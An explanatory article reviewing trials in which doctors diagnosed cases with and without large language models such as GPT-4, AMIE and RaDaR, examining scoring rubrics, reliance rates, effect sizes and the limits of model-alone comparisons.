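# Doctors using large language models for diagnosis: what trials and practice show

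## What does it mean to diagnose with a chatbot, and how is it scored?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system, trained on text, that writes answers to questions. People mostly use one through a chatbot, a program for typed conversation such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A doctor can type a patient's case into a chatbot and ask what the illness might be. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2024 many American health systems offered their staff a chatbot for clinical use, often with little or no training. Since 2023 researchers have run trials comparing doctors with and without an LLM, and in several of them the model alone scored higher than the doctors who had access to it.

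In most LLM trials of diagnosis, a doctor or a model reads a vignette, which is a written patient case, and graders mark the response. In 1959, Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed in *Science* that difficult written cases be the test for any diagnostic system. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes such cases as the standard ever since.

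### From complaint to diagnosis

The patient's complaint suggests a few hypotheses, which guide what the doctor asks, examines and measures. The doctor then condenses the findings into a short statement of the problem, narrows the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the findings) and picks tests to distinguish between the conditions that remain. According to Temple University's *RENE Score Interpretion Guide* (2024), a guide to assessing kidney specialists in training, a trainee who cannot narrow the list may order very few tests or every test imaginable, or may not prioritize the most likely or most dangerous conditions.

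A patient's findings often fit more than one explanation. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lung who improves and then gets worse. The medical team suspects that the drug has stopped working. An AI model that has scanned the records points to a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. Either explanation would account for the decline, so the doctor has to look for evidence that would be expected with only one of them, and to weigh findings against a diagnosis as heavily as findings for it.

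In most trials the chatbot takes part only in the later steps of diagnosis, after a clinician has collected, selected and summarised the patient's history, physical examination and laboratory results in a vignette. Goh and colleagues took their six cases from a set of 105 based on real patients and replaced terms that would have given the answer away. For example, they changed "livedo reticularis" to a purple, red, lacy rash.

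A chatbot answers in text, often at length. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024, on published case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In one case, the decisive test had been a blood ammonia measurement. The model listed twenty tests, including protein clearance in the stool and genetic sequencing, but not ammonia. In another, the patient was infected with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. The model put anthrax first and the right infection third, and still earned full marks, because any list that includes the right diagnosis gets the top score on the scale used (the Bond score, from 0 to 5). Across 143 cases, o1-preview's list included the right diagnosis 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. Both figures describe the same answers, so a claim that a chatbot is "right" in some share of cases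 means little without knowing how the answers were scored.

### Control doctors, assisted doctors and the model alone

Goh and colleagues ran the trial that later studies refer to most often. It took place in November and December 2023 and used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They randomly assigned 50 doctors to two groups. Control doctors could consult their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate, but no LLM. Assisted doctors had the same resources plus a ChatGPT account. To test the model alone, a researcher gave GPT-4 the same cases as the doctors three times and left its replies unedited. Graders marked all the answers without knowing where they came from.

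Because doctors were randomly assigned to have the chatbot or not, a difference in scores between the two groups measures the effect of having access to it. All 22 assisted doctors whose chat logs were available tried the chatbot, but they could use it however they liked, and a doctor who looked up one term counts the same as one who pasted in the whole case. Similar scores could mean that the chatbot gave poor answers or that doctors disregarded good ones.

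Comparing the model alone with control doctors shows whether the model can score higher than they do from the text of a case. It cannot show that the model could do the doctor's job, because someone had already interviewed and examined the patient and decided which facts to include in the vignette, as Goh and colleagues acknowledge. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the analysis treats the three runs of GPT-4 as three attempts by a single participant.

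The gap between the model alone and doctors using it is the hardest to interpret. It may partly reflect good advice that the doctors didn't use, but some of it may come from the prompt (the instructions typed into the model). The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, while the doctors wrote their own without training and had an hour for up to six cases. The journal article describes the researchers' prompt as containing no examples, but its preprint, *Influence of a Large Language Model on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), describes it as including the worked example the doctors had seen.

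This design cannot show how a particular doctor responded to a particular answer, because assisted doctors do not record an opinion before they consult the chatbot. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a sequential design. Its 46 physicians answered dermatology questions unaided, saw the answer of a retrieval-augmented system (a model that looks up documents and cites them), and then kept or changed their own answers. But a sequential design cannot separate the system's effect from the effect of thinking about the question again.

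### The structured-reflection rubric

Grading only the final diagnosis would miss most of the reasoning described above, so Goh and colleagues adapted structured reflection, an exercise from research on how doctors think, and graded the whole exercise. For each case, the doctor writes down three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps, such as tests. Findings against a diagnosis include those that contradict it and expected findings that are missing.

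A plausible candidate diagnosis earns 1 point. The findings for it earn 0, 1 or 2 points, and so do the findings against it. An implausible candidate earns no point itself, but sensible reasoning about it still earns points. The final diagnosis earns 2 points if it is the best answer and 1 if it is plausible or too vague.

Those parts come to 17 points. Next steps earn up to 2 points, but it is unclear from the wording whether that means 2 in total or 2 for each step. Brodeur and colleagues, who reused the rubric, describe it as 2 for each step, which would make the maximum 23. The reported scores, however, suggest the maximum is 19. The preprint gives medians of 76.3% for assisted doctors and 73.7% for control doctors, which are 14.5 and 14 points out of 19. Half points occur because the trial averaged two graders' marks. The quartiles (65.8%, 86.8%, 63.2% and 84.2%) also convert to 12.5,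 16.5, 12 and 16 points. Out of 23, the nearest half points would give medians of 76.1% and 73.9%.

The trial's supplement includes one of the six cases, which Medical Brief summarises. A 76-year-old man has severe pain in his low back, buttocks and calves when he walks. It began a few days after doctors widened a coronary artery with a balloon and gave him the blood thinner heparin for 48 hours. He feels feverish and tired, and he is newly anaemic. The likely diagnosis is cholesterol embolism, in which fragments of cholesterol break off an artery wall and lodge in smaller vessels. FOX 29's *ChatGPT outperformed doctors in diagnostic accuracy, study reveals* names that condition among the trial's cases. The answer and marks below are invented to show how the points add up.

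| Candidate (0–1) | Findings for (0–2) | Findings against (0–2) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol embolism: 1 | Began days after a catheter passed through the arteries; fever, tiredness: 2 | Pain comes with walking, which also fits long-standing narrowed arteries: 1 | 4 |
| Bleeding behind the abdomen: 1 | Heparin, new anaemia, back pain: 2 | Blank: 0 | 3 |
| Narrowed spinal canal: 1 | Pain in the back: 1 | Came on within days; does not explain fever or anaemia: 2 | 4 |

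The invented doctor settles on cholesterol embolism (2 points) and proposes kidney tests and a scan of the abdomen (1 point). The total is 14 of 19, or 73.7%, which is also the median control doctor's score. A good entry in the blank box would have raised it to 16, or 84.2%. Choosing bleeding, a plausible but wrong final diagnosis, would have lowered it to 13, or 68.4%. The empty box therefore lost the doctor two points, twice as many as the wrong diagnosis would have.

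News reports tended to present the score as diagnostic accuracy. FOX 29 wrote that ChatGPT alone reached 90% accuracy "in diagnosing the conditions". The paper reported a median of 92% for GPT-4 in 2023, but this is the share of rubric points earned. Only 2 of the 19 points depend on the final diagnosis, so someone who got every final diagnosis wrong could still score 89%.

One rubric point equals 5.3 percentage points. The adjusted difference of 2 percentage points between assisted and control doctors is therefore 0.38 of a rubric point per case, less than the smallest step on the averaged scale. GPT-4 alone outscored control doctors by 16 percentage points, or 3.04 rubric points, about what a doctor would earn for one fully argued "for" box and one more plausible candidate. Goh and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 8 percentage points, or about 1.5 rubric points.

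Graders also disagree with each other. In the trial, two graders counted as disagreeing only when their marks differed by more than 10% of the final score, or nearly two points at the top of the scale. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.66. When Brodeur and colleagues applied the rubric to o1-preview's answers, their two graders' kappa was 0.42.

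The use of structured reflection has spread. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2026 comparison of answers in English and Polish, uses it as the main score, and doctors complete the same grid in a trial whose registry entry Syfrah (2025) reproduces. But accuracy on multiple-choice and short-answer questions is still the dominant measure, and studies with rubrics tend to build their own, according to *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study protocol. The same percentage in two trials may therefore measure different things.

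### Reliance, and what an average can hide

A rubric score grades the answer and leaves out how the doctor arrived at it. Two errors are possible when a doctor has advice to hand. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one cause of over-reliance. Chanda and colleagues measure both sides with a pair of rates that they take from Schemmer and colleagues:

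- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases where the doctor was wrong, the model was right and the doctor switched to the model's answer ÷ all cases where the doctor was wrong and the model was right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases where the doctor was right, the model was wrong and the doctor kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the doctor was right and the model was wrong.

Ideally both rates are 100%. A doctor who always defers to the tool has a RAIR near 100% and an RSR near zero, and a doctor who ignores it has the reverse. The physicians in the dermatology study, who were advised by a system built on Llama-4 Scout, scored about 64% on each. Calculating either rate requires a first answer from the doctor and a clear line between right and wrong, so the scores from Goh and colleagues' trial can't be used to calculate them.

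Complementarity is a stricter standard than beating control doctors: the doctor and the model together must do better than either alone.

In an invented set of 100 cases, a doctor working alone is right in 70 and a model working alone is right in 80. Both are right in 60 cases, only the model in 20, only the doctor in 10, and neither in 10. Suppose the doctor sees the model's answers either without an explanation or with a persuasive one, and that the doctor doesn't change an answer when the model agrees with it.

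| Invented result | Bare answer | Persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor switches to the right answer (of 20) | 8 (RAIR 40%) | 16 (RAIR 80%) |
| Doctor keeps the right answer (of 10) | 9 (RSR 90%) | 4 (RSR 40%) |
| Right answers abandoned | 1 | 6 |
| Right at the end (of 100) | 60 + 8 + 9 = 77 | 60 + 16 + 4 = 80 |

Doctors get three more cases right overall with the persuasive form, but they also give up six correct diagnoses, compared with one with the bare form. Neither form achieves complementarity, because the higher score, 80, only equals the model's score alone. A doctor with the higher RAIR and the higher RSR would reach 60 + 16 + 9 = 85, and a doctor who always knew whom to believe would reach 90.

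Assistance changes the number of right answers by RAIR times the cases that only the model gets right, minus (1 − RSR) times the cases that only the doctor gets right. The second group shrinks as models improve. If the model were right in 95 of the 100 cases and the unassisted doctor were right in only two of the other five, a doctor who always deferred would rise from 70 right answers to 95 but get those two wrong. That loss would barely change the average and would be hard to measure in a trial. Of the 736 decisions that Chanda and colleagues collected, the physician was right and the system wrong in only 48.

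## Did access to a chatbot make doctors better diagnosticians?

The randomised trials had mixed results. In 2023, Goh and colleagues found almost no difference between doctors with GPT-4 and doctors without it. In three other trials, covering difficult published cases, treatment decisions and rare diseases, doctors with a model scored higher than doctors without one. Three of the four trials also tested the model alone, and the assisted doctors did not outscore it in any of them.

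### GPT-4 on six unpublished cases

Goh and colleagues used email to recruit 50 US-licensed doctors from Stanford University, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the University of Virginia. Twenty-six were attendings, who have finished their training, and 24 were residents, who are still training in a specialty. Forty-four worked in internal medicine, and the median doctor had three years in practice. Fourteen had used an LLM once or never, and another 15 used one less than once a month. The researchers picked cases with several plausible explanations and avoided extremely rare diseases. The cases had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

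The median doctor finished five of the six cases in the hour. Assisted doctors completed 125 cases and control doctors 119. Assisted doctors led by 2 percentage points after adjustment for differences in doctors' ability and case difficulty. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −4 to 8 points. So a benefit of more than 8 points is unlikely, but a benefit of 5 points would fit the data almost as well as no benefit. Including unfinished cases did not change the estimate.

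Results for the final diagnosis alone were similar. When graders sorted them into wrong, partly right and best, assisted doctors had 1.4 times the odds of a better grade (interval 0.7 to 2.8). When the researchers counted partly right answers as right, the odds ratio was 1.9 (0.9 to 4.0). Both estimates favour the assisted doctors, but both could be due to chance.

Doctors with more practice using LLMs may benefit more from them. Among doctors who used one more than once a month, the median score was 79% with GPT-4 and 74% without, an adjusted difference of 5 points (−7 to 16). Among the rest, the adjusted difference was −0.5 points (−8 to 7). But the first group included only nine doctors with GPT-4 and twelve without, too few to tell whether practice helps. A later trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, enrolled 60 doctors who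 had all received AI training.

Seniority made little difference. The adjusted gain was 3 points for residents (−6 to 11) and 0.5 for attendings. The article gives the interval for attendings as −9 to 1, which must be a mistake, because an interval centered on 0.5 that starts at −9 should end near 10.

Doctors with chatbot access were a little faster, with a median of 519 seconds per case against 565. After adjustment, the difference was 82 seconds, but the confidence interval runs from 195 seconds saved to 31 seconds lost. Doctors who used LLMs at least monthly saved more, about 140 seconds, but that estimate is also too imprecise to exclude the possibility that they saved no time.

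GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the control doctors, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30 points. Half of its scores fell between 82% and 97%. Goh and colleagues write that the model also significantly outperformed the doctors who could consult it, but the article reports a statistical test only for the comparison with the control doctors. Subtracting the 2-point benefit of access leaves a gap of about 14 points between the model and the assisted doctors. If the confidence interval for that gap were as wide as the published one, it would run from about zero to 28 points.

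### Google's model on published puzzles

Researchers at Google ran a similar comparison on much harder cases, and their model did help. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues tested the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on medical questions, conversations between doctors and patients, and summaries of health records. The study first appeared as a preprint in 2023, so AMIE belongs to the same generation as the GPT-4 that Goh and colleagues used.

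The 302 cases came from Massachusetts General Hospital's clinicopathological conferences, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In these conferences an expert reasons through a real patient's case before learning the confirmed diagnosis. Twenty US internists, with a median of nine years' experience, took part. The researchers paired doctors of similar experience and gave both members of a pair the same cases. Each doctor first wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses without help. One doctor in each pair then revised their list using search engines and the usual references, while the other could also use AMIE. A specialist who had read the full published case judged the lists without knowing where each came from.

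Both doctors reviewed the case a second time, so the search group shows how much a list improves when a doctor thinks again and looks things up. Any further improvement in the other group probably comes from AMIE.

| Who made the list | Right diagnosis anywhere on the list | Right diagnosis in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Doctors with search | 44.4% | 24.3% |
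| Doctors with AMIE | 51.7% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

Doctors using AMIE listed the right diagnosis in 156 of the 302 cases, compared with 134 for doctors using search. The two groups ranked it first almost equally often, about three cases apart, so AMIE helped doctors think of the right diagnosis much more than it helped them choose it.

Lists also got longer, from an average of 6.4 diagnoses without help to 6.9 with search and 7.6 with AMIE. A longer list is more likely to contain the right diagnosis. The specialists still rated the lists made with AMIE as more appropriate, at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.80 for those made with search. The value of a longer list to a patient depends on which tests the doctor orders because of it, and the trial did not measure that.

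The abstract compares the 51.7% with 36.1% for clinicians without AMIE's help, but that baseline seems to belong to the search group. The article reports that in the AMIE group, 73 lists gained the right diagnosis after the doctor consulted the model and 11 lost it, so the group must have started with 94 right lists, or 31.1%. In the search group, 37 lists gained it and 12 lost it, which gives a starting point of 109, or 36.1%. By that arithmetic, the AMIE group improved by 20.5 points and the search group by 8.3, so AMIE's advantage is about 12 points instead of the 7 between the final scores. Some of those 12 points may be luck, because a group that starts low by chance tends to catch up. In both groups, doctors dropped the right diagnosis from roughly one in nine of the lists that had it at the start.

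All the participants were internists, and AMIE did not consistently help them more outside their own field. In the 42 neurology cases, 51.2% of lists were right with AMIE and 36.6% with search, a larger gap than in internal medicine (52.8% and 47.8%). But in the 33 paediatric cases, doctors did slightly worse with AMIE (30.3%) than with search (33.3%). AMIE alone was also weaker on paediatric cases, with 45.5% of its lists right.

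AMIE alone still outscored the doctors who used it, by 7.4 points for the whole list and 4 points for first place, although it had only the text of the case and the doctors also saw the images and tables. Longer lists did not explain its lead, since it scored 59.4% when the researchers limited it to as many diagnoses as the doctors had named. McDuff and colleagues interviewed the doctors and suggest some reasons for the gap. Doctors tended to stick to the list they had already written, and the two-step design may have made that worse. Some said that their own follow-up questions could lead AMIE towards conclusions the evidence didn't support. They also wanted the model to indicate when it was unsure.

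Doctors who used AMIE took no longer than those who searched, with both groups spending a little over seven minutes on the revision. That time doesn't include writing up a case, because the doctors worked from published reports. These reports also contain enough clues for a specialist to reach the answer, which is seldom true of a patient's first appointment.

Models have improved at this kind of case since the trial. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview, a 2024 model, on 70 cases from the same series and found that it listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6% of them, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. In an automated comparison by McDuff and colleagues, AMIE included the right diagnosis in its list more often than GPT-4 did, and ranked it first about as often.

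### Treatment decisions

A doctor may have several reasonable options after making a diagnosis. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2-centimetre lump found by accident in the upper part of the lung. An immediate biopsy might be right for someone unlikely to come back, a scan for someone reluctant to have a procedure, and repeated imaging for someone with a short life expectancy.

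Many of the researchers from the 2023 diagnosis trial worked on this one and kept nearly the same set-up, with GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus, the same two groups and a one-hour limit. The trial ran from 30 November 2023 to 21 April 2024, and 92 physicians from the same three medical centres each worked on up to five cases.

Doctors received the cases in stages and could not change an answer after reading more. In one case, a 72-year-old develops an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder removal, and the doctor has to choose tests, decide about blood thinners and plan the follow-up. The article includes a strong answer to this case that earned 21 of 23 points on the rubric and a weak one that earned 8.

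Assisted doctors averaged 43.0% and control doctors 35.7%. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The scores look low because a panel of experts gave points for every answer it considered reasonable, and no doctor would be expected to list them all, so a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail.

Assisted doctors spent about two minutes longer on each case (119 seconds after adjustment) than control doctors, who averaged eleven and a half minutes. The extra time explains little of the higher score, since allowing for it reduced the benefit only to 5.4 points. The length of the answers explains more. When the researchers allowed for the number of characters each doctor wrote, the benefit fell to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7).

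The rubric gave credit for right answers and took nothing off for wrong ones, so writing more could raise a doctor's score, up to a maximum for each question, but never lower it. A longer answer might mean that the doctor had considered more or had copied more from the chatbot, and the adjustment can't distinguish between the two.

To see whether assisted doctors also made more dangerous suggestions, one reviewer rated every response for possible harm without knowing which group it came from. The reviewer judged 7.7% of assisted responses and 7.5% of control responses capable of severe harm. The likelihood of harm was rated high for 4.2% of assisted responses and 2.9% of control responses, and medium for 8.5% and 11.4% respectively.

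On the questions about diagnosis, such as what might explain a lump in the lung, assisted doctors scored 56.8% and control doctors 45.8%, an adjusted difference of 12.1 points (3.1 to 21.0). That was the largest benefit in any category, about twice the 6.1 points on the questions about management. The two trials therefore don't show that GPT-4 helps doctors with treatment but not with diagnosis.

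GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the assisted doctors. The estimated difference was 0.9 points in the model's favour, with an interval from −7.2 to 9.0. The model scored 7.3 points higher than the control doctors, but that interval included zero (−0.7 to 15.4). The best-known finding of the 2023 diagnosis trial was that the model scored far higher than the doctors who could consult it. That finding did not recur with the same model a few months later. The interval for the model's lead over the assisted doctors includes a gap like the one between AMIE and its users, but excludes a gap of 14 points.

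### Rare diseases

Models could help diagnose rare diseases, because most doctors have never seen most of them. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built RaDaR, a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers). They trained an existing open model on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 cases that an LLM had written from rare disease databases. RaDaR has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which makes it small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers.

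In January 2026 the researchers recruited 84 doctors from 28 hospitals through social media. The doctors worked in paediatrics, internal medicine or neurology, and each received five cases from their own specialty. The cases came from real patients at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, and the researchers cut each record off before the diagnosis or any decisive test appeared. Each doctor first gave a diagnosis unaided. Then the control group searched the internet without LLMs, while the assisted group could use both the internet and RaDaR.

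Without help, the control doctors diagnosed 11.5% of cases correctly, and the doctors who would later use RaDaR diagnosed 13.3%. Accuracy rose to 28.0% when the control doctors searched the internet, and to 49.4% when the other group used both RaDaR and the internet. The difference of 21.4 points (11.2 to 31.7) is about one more correct diagnosis for every five patients. Both groups spent a little under four minutes on each case.

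This is the largest benefit in any of the four trials, but the evidence has some weaknesses. Eight of the 84 doctors did not finish, and the researchers left them out of the analysis, leaving 40 control doctors and 36 assisted doctors. If 42 doctors started in each group, six dropped out of the RaDaR group. Even if all six had got every case wrong, the assisted average would have been about 42%, still 14 points above the control average.

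The marking is a greater concern, because graders accepted a "closely related" diagnosis as correct and the article is inconsistent about what they were marking. The methods describe a single final diagnosis, while a figure caption describes a list that only had to include the right disease. If doctors could submit lists, the chatbot may have helped partly by getting the right disease onto the list more often without moving it to the top, as happened with AMIE.

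Assisted doctors were also more confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 65.9% of those cases, compared with 27.1% for control doctors. RaDaR's answers apparently removed doubts that doctors using search still had.

Chen and colleagues did not publish a score for RaDaR alone on the 50 trial cases. The nearest figure comes from a larger set of 211 patients at the same hospital, where RaDaR included the right disease among its five suggestions 66.9% of the time. The doctors using RaDaR in the trial scored much lower, at 49.4%, but they had to settle on one diagnosis and the patients were different. It is therefore unknown whether the doctors rejected correct suggestions.

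### Pooled estimates

Single trials with a few dozen doctors can easily miss a modest benefit. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 15 studies published between January 2020 and June 2025, with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. Doctors with an LLM were more accurate than those without one, with a Hedges' g of 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29). Hedges' g is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a value of 0.20 means the average assisted doctor does better than about 58% of unassisted doctors.

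The 2023 diagnosis trial was too small to reliably detect a benefit of that size. Goh and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 16.2 points when they planned it, so a g of 0.20 would be about 3.2 points on their rubric. That is close to the 2 points they found, but their trial could reliably detect only a benefit of 8 points or more. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting 3.2 points would need about 390 unrelated cases in each group. Cases solved by the same doctor tend to have similar scores, so the number rises to between 470 and 630. At five cases per doctor, that is roughly 95 to 125 doctors in each group, compared with 25 in their trial.

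The pooled estimate compares doctors with and without a model, so it can't show whether assisted doctors do better than the model alone. Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?*, reviewed studies of models that read medical images along with text. Doctors with such a model were more accurate than doctors without one, but results for the models alone were mixed.

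UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a research summary from the University of California, San Francisco, describes a study in which the combined diagnoses of one clinician and one LLM were more accurate than those of either alone. Combining two sets of diagnoses differs from giving a doctor a chatbot, because a fixed rule for merging two lists gives the model's suggestions some weight in every case, whereas a doctor may never ask for them, or may read them and disregard them.

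### Why some trials found a benefit

The scores in different rows of this table measure different things, so only comparisons within a row make sense.

| Trial | Model and date | Task and score | Doctors without the model | Assisted doctors | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4, November–December 2023 | Diagnosis in six general cases; median share of rubric points | 74% | 76% | 92% |
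| McDuff and colleagues | AMIE (built on PaLM 2), 2023 | 302 published puzzles; right diagnosis on a list of up to ten | 44.4% with search, 33.6% without | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| The management trial | GPT-4, November 2023–April 2024 | Treatment and testing in five cases; mean share of rubric points | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | RaDaR, January 2026 | Rare diseases, five cases per doctor; share right | 28.0% | 49.4% | No score on these cases |

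The two GPT-4 trials are the easiest to compare. Doctors from the same three medical centres used the same model through the same ChatGPT interface, in sessions of the same length and over overlapping dates, so a better model or interface can't explain why assisted doctors gained 6.5 points in one trial and 2 in the other. The 4.5-point difference could be due to chance, since combining the uncertainty in both trials gives it an interval of roughly −3 to 12. GPT-4 may have helped doctors about equally in both trials, with only the larger one large enough to detect the benefit.

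If the gap is real, the scoring is a likely cause. In the diagnosis trial, the structured-reflection grid limited what a long chatbot answer could add. In the management trial, doctors answered open questions and earned credit for each reasonable statement. Chatbots are good at producing many of these, and the benefit fell by more than two fifths when the researchers adjusted for the length of answers. The doctors in the management trial also had basic instruction in using GPT-4, and more of them already used LLMs at least monthly (54% against 42%).

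The doctors' prior knowledge probably matters too. Doctors often miss a rare disease because it never comes to mind. Looking up a suggested disease and comparing it with the patient is much easier than thinking of it unprompted. In the hospital puzzles, AMIE also helped mainly by getting the right disease onto the list. Goh and colleagues had avoided exceedingly rare diseases, so their doctors may have needed less help thinking of candidates. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because a model that scored 92% could clearly have helped doctors who scored 74%.

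How the case reaches the model may also matter. In McDuff and colleagues' trial, the AMIE window already contained the text of the case and a suggested first question, which asked for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them. Every doctor who followed the suggestion got AMIE's opinion on the whole case. Goh and colleagues gave their doctors a ChatGPT account and let them decide what to enter. But the doctors in the management trial also had to put their own questions to ChatGPT, and they still did better than the control group, so a preloaded case isn't essential.

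The measured benefit also depends on what the control doctors are allowed to use. Doctors with AMIE listed the right disease about 18 percentage points more often than doctors with no help, and 7 points more often than doctors who could search. If a study takes away the control doctors' usual references, the measured benefit will include much of what a search engine could have provided.

A newer or more specialised model could account for some of the benefit in the rare-disease trial. But none of the four trials gave different models to different groups of doctors, so we can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task. In the 2023 diagnosis trial, a stronger model would probably have made little difference, because GPT-4 could score 92% on the cases on its own, while doctors using it scored 76%.

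## How far can the model-alone score be trusted?

GPT-4's median score of 92% in the 2023 diagnosis trial comes from only eighteen answers, three for each of the six cases. For each answer, a researcher pasted in the whole vignette, the questions on the doctors' answer form and a prompt the team had refined. Goh and colleagues do not say which cases they used to refine the prompt. If they used the same six, the score partly reflects a prompt fitted to the test cases.

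The comparison between GPT-4 alone and the control doctors was exploratory. The researchers ran it alongside several others and did not correct for the higher chance of a false positive. Its p-value was 0.03, which means that if GPT-4 were no better than the doctors, a gap at least this large would appear about 3 times in 100. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the simplest correction for two comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.025, and the result would not meet it.

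GPT-4's 16-point lead has a wide interval, from 2 to 30 points, largely because the analysis treats GPT-4 as one participant, and any one participant may be unusually good. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the journal version of their preprint, gave the same six cases to o1-preview, once each. Its median score was 97%, and its estimated lead over the control doctors was 20.2 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 40.9. The newer model scored higher, but the statistical evidence for its lead was weaker, probably because it answered each case once instead of three times. The upper quartile of its scores was 100%, so the six cases can no longer distinguish between good models.

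The 92% score therefore supports only the narrow claim that GPT-4 in late 2023, given six typed-up cases and a carefully prepared prompt, filled in the reflection grid more fully than a typical doctor did. It does not show what the doctors would have scored by copying the chatbot's answers to their own prompts.

### Cases that clinicians had already summarised

Brodeur and colleagues also tested models on hospital records that had not been edited into vignettes. The records came from 76 randomly selected patients who came to the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and were then admitted to a medical ward or intensive care.

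The researchers took text from each patient's record at triage (when a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor), at the emergency doctor's assessment, and at admission. They gave the same text to o1 (OpenAI, December 2024), GPT-4o and two attending internists, and each wrote a list of up to five possible diagnoses. Two other internists graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

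| Moment | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for 51 patients and the doctors for 42 and 38. At admission, it was right for 62 and the better doctor for 60. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two time points. So the model's lead does not depend on a neatly written vignette, but its lead over the better doctor almost disappeared once the record was full.

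The model and the two doctors worked from messy records, but those records already contained the conclusions of clinicians who had met the patient. According to the preprint by Brodeur and colleagues, the triage data included a presumptive diagnosis, and the later notes included the emergency doctor's reasoning and the admitting team's assessment and plan. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected to a press release that referred to "emergency room decisions", because the task was to write a second opinion, not to manage patients in real time.

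The grading was less reliable than the percentages make it look. The two graders gave the same mark to only 54% of the lists before discussion. They could also guess whether a human or an AI had written each list, and the first grader chose "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the second for 94.4%. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding worked, but the first grader guessed the source of 16.4% of the lists and was right for 15.2%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, about nine in ten of that grader's guesses were correct, and the grader could recognise roughly one list in seven.

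### Credit for completeness

A chatbot can fill in every box of a grid in seconds, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may leave some blank. The final diagnosis is worth only 2 points in Goh and colleagues' rubric, a small share of the total, so a thorough answer can score well without being especially accurate.

In one of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments, o1-preview did much better than GPT-4 and doctors at writing up its reasoning, but was not clearly better at spotting dangerous diseases. The experiment used 20 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each in four stages, and graded the written reasoning on a 10-point scale. o1-preview got a perfect score on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 47 of 80 for GPT-4, 28 of 80 for attendings and 16 of 72 for residents. The researchers also measured what share of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a doctor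 has to consider early, appeared in the answers at the triage stage. o1-preview's median was 92%, which was not significantly higher than that of GPT-4 or the doctors, but with at most 18 answers per group, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

The same doubt applies to the five cases from the management trial, whose rubric never penalised a longer answer. o1-preview's median score was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for control doctors. The scores also come from two separate rounds of grading. Brodeur and colleagues had two doctors mark o1-preview's answers and took the other scores from the earlier trial. A physician writing as allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the 55-point gap between o1-preview and the control doctors "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority over physicians."

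But models also do well when longer answers don't score higher. In the emergency cases, every list stopped at five diagnoses. On 101 of the published hospital puzzles from a study by Google researchers, o1-preview put the right diagnosis first more often than the doctors in that study had.

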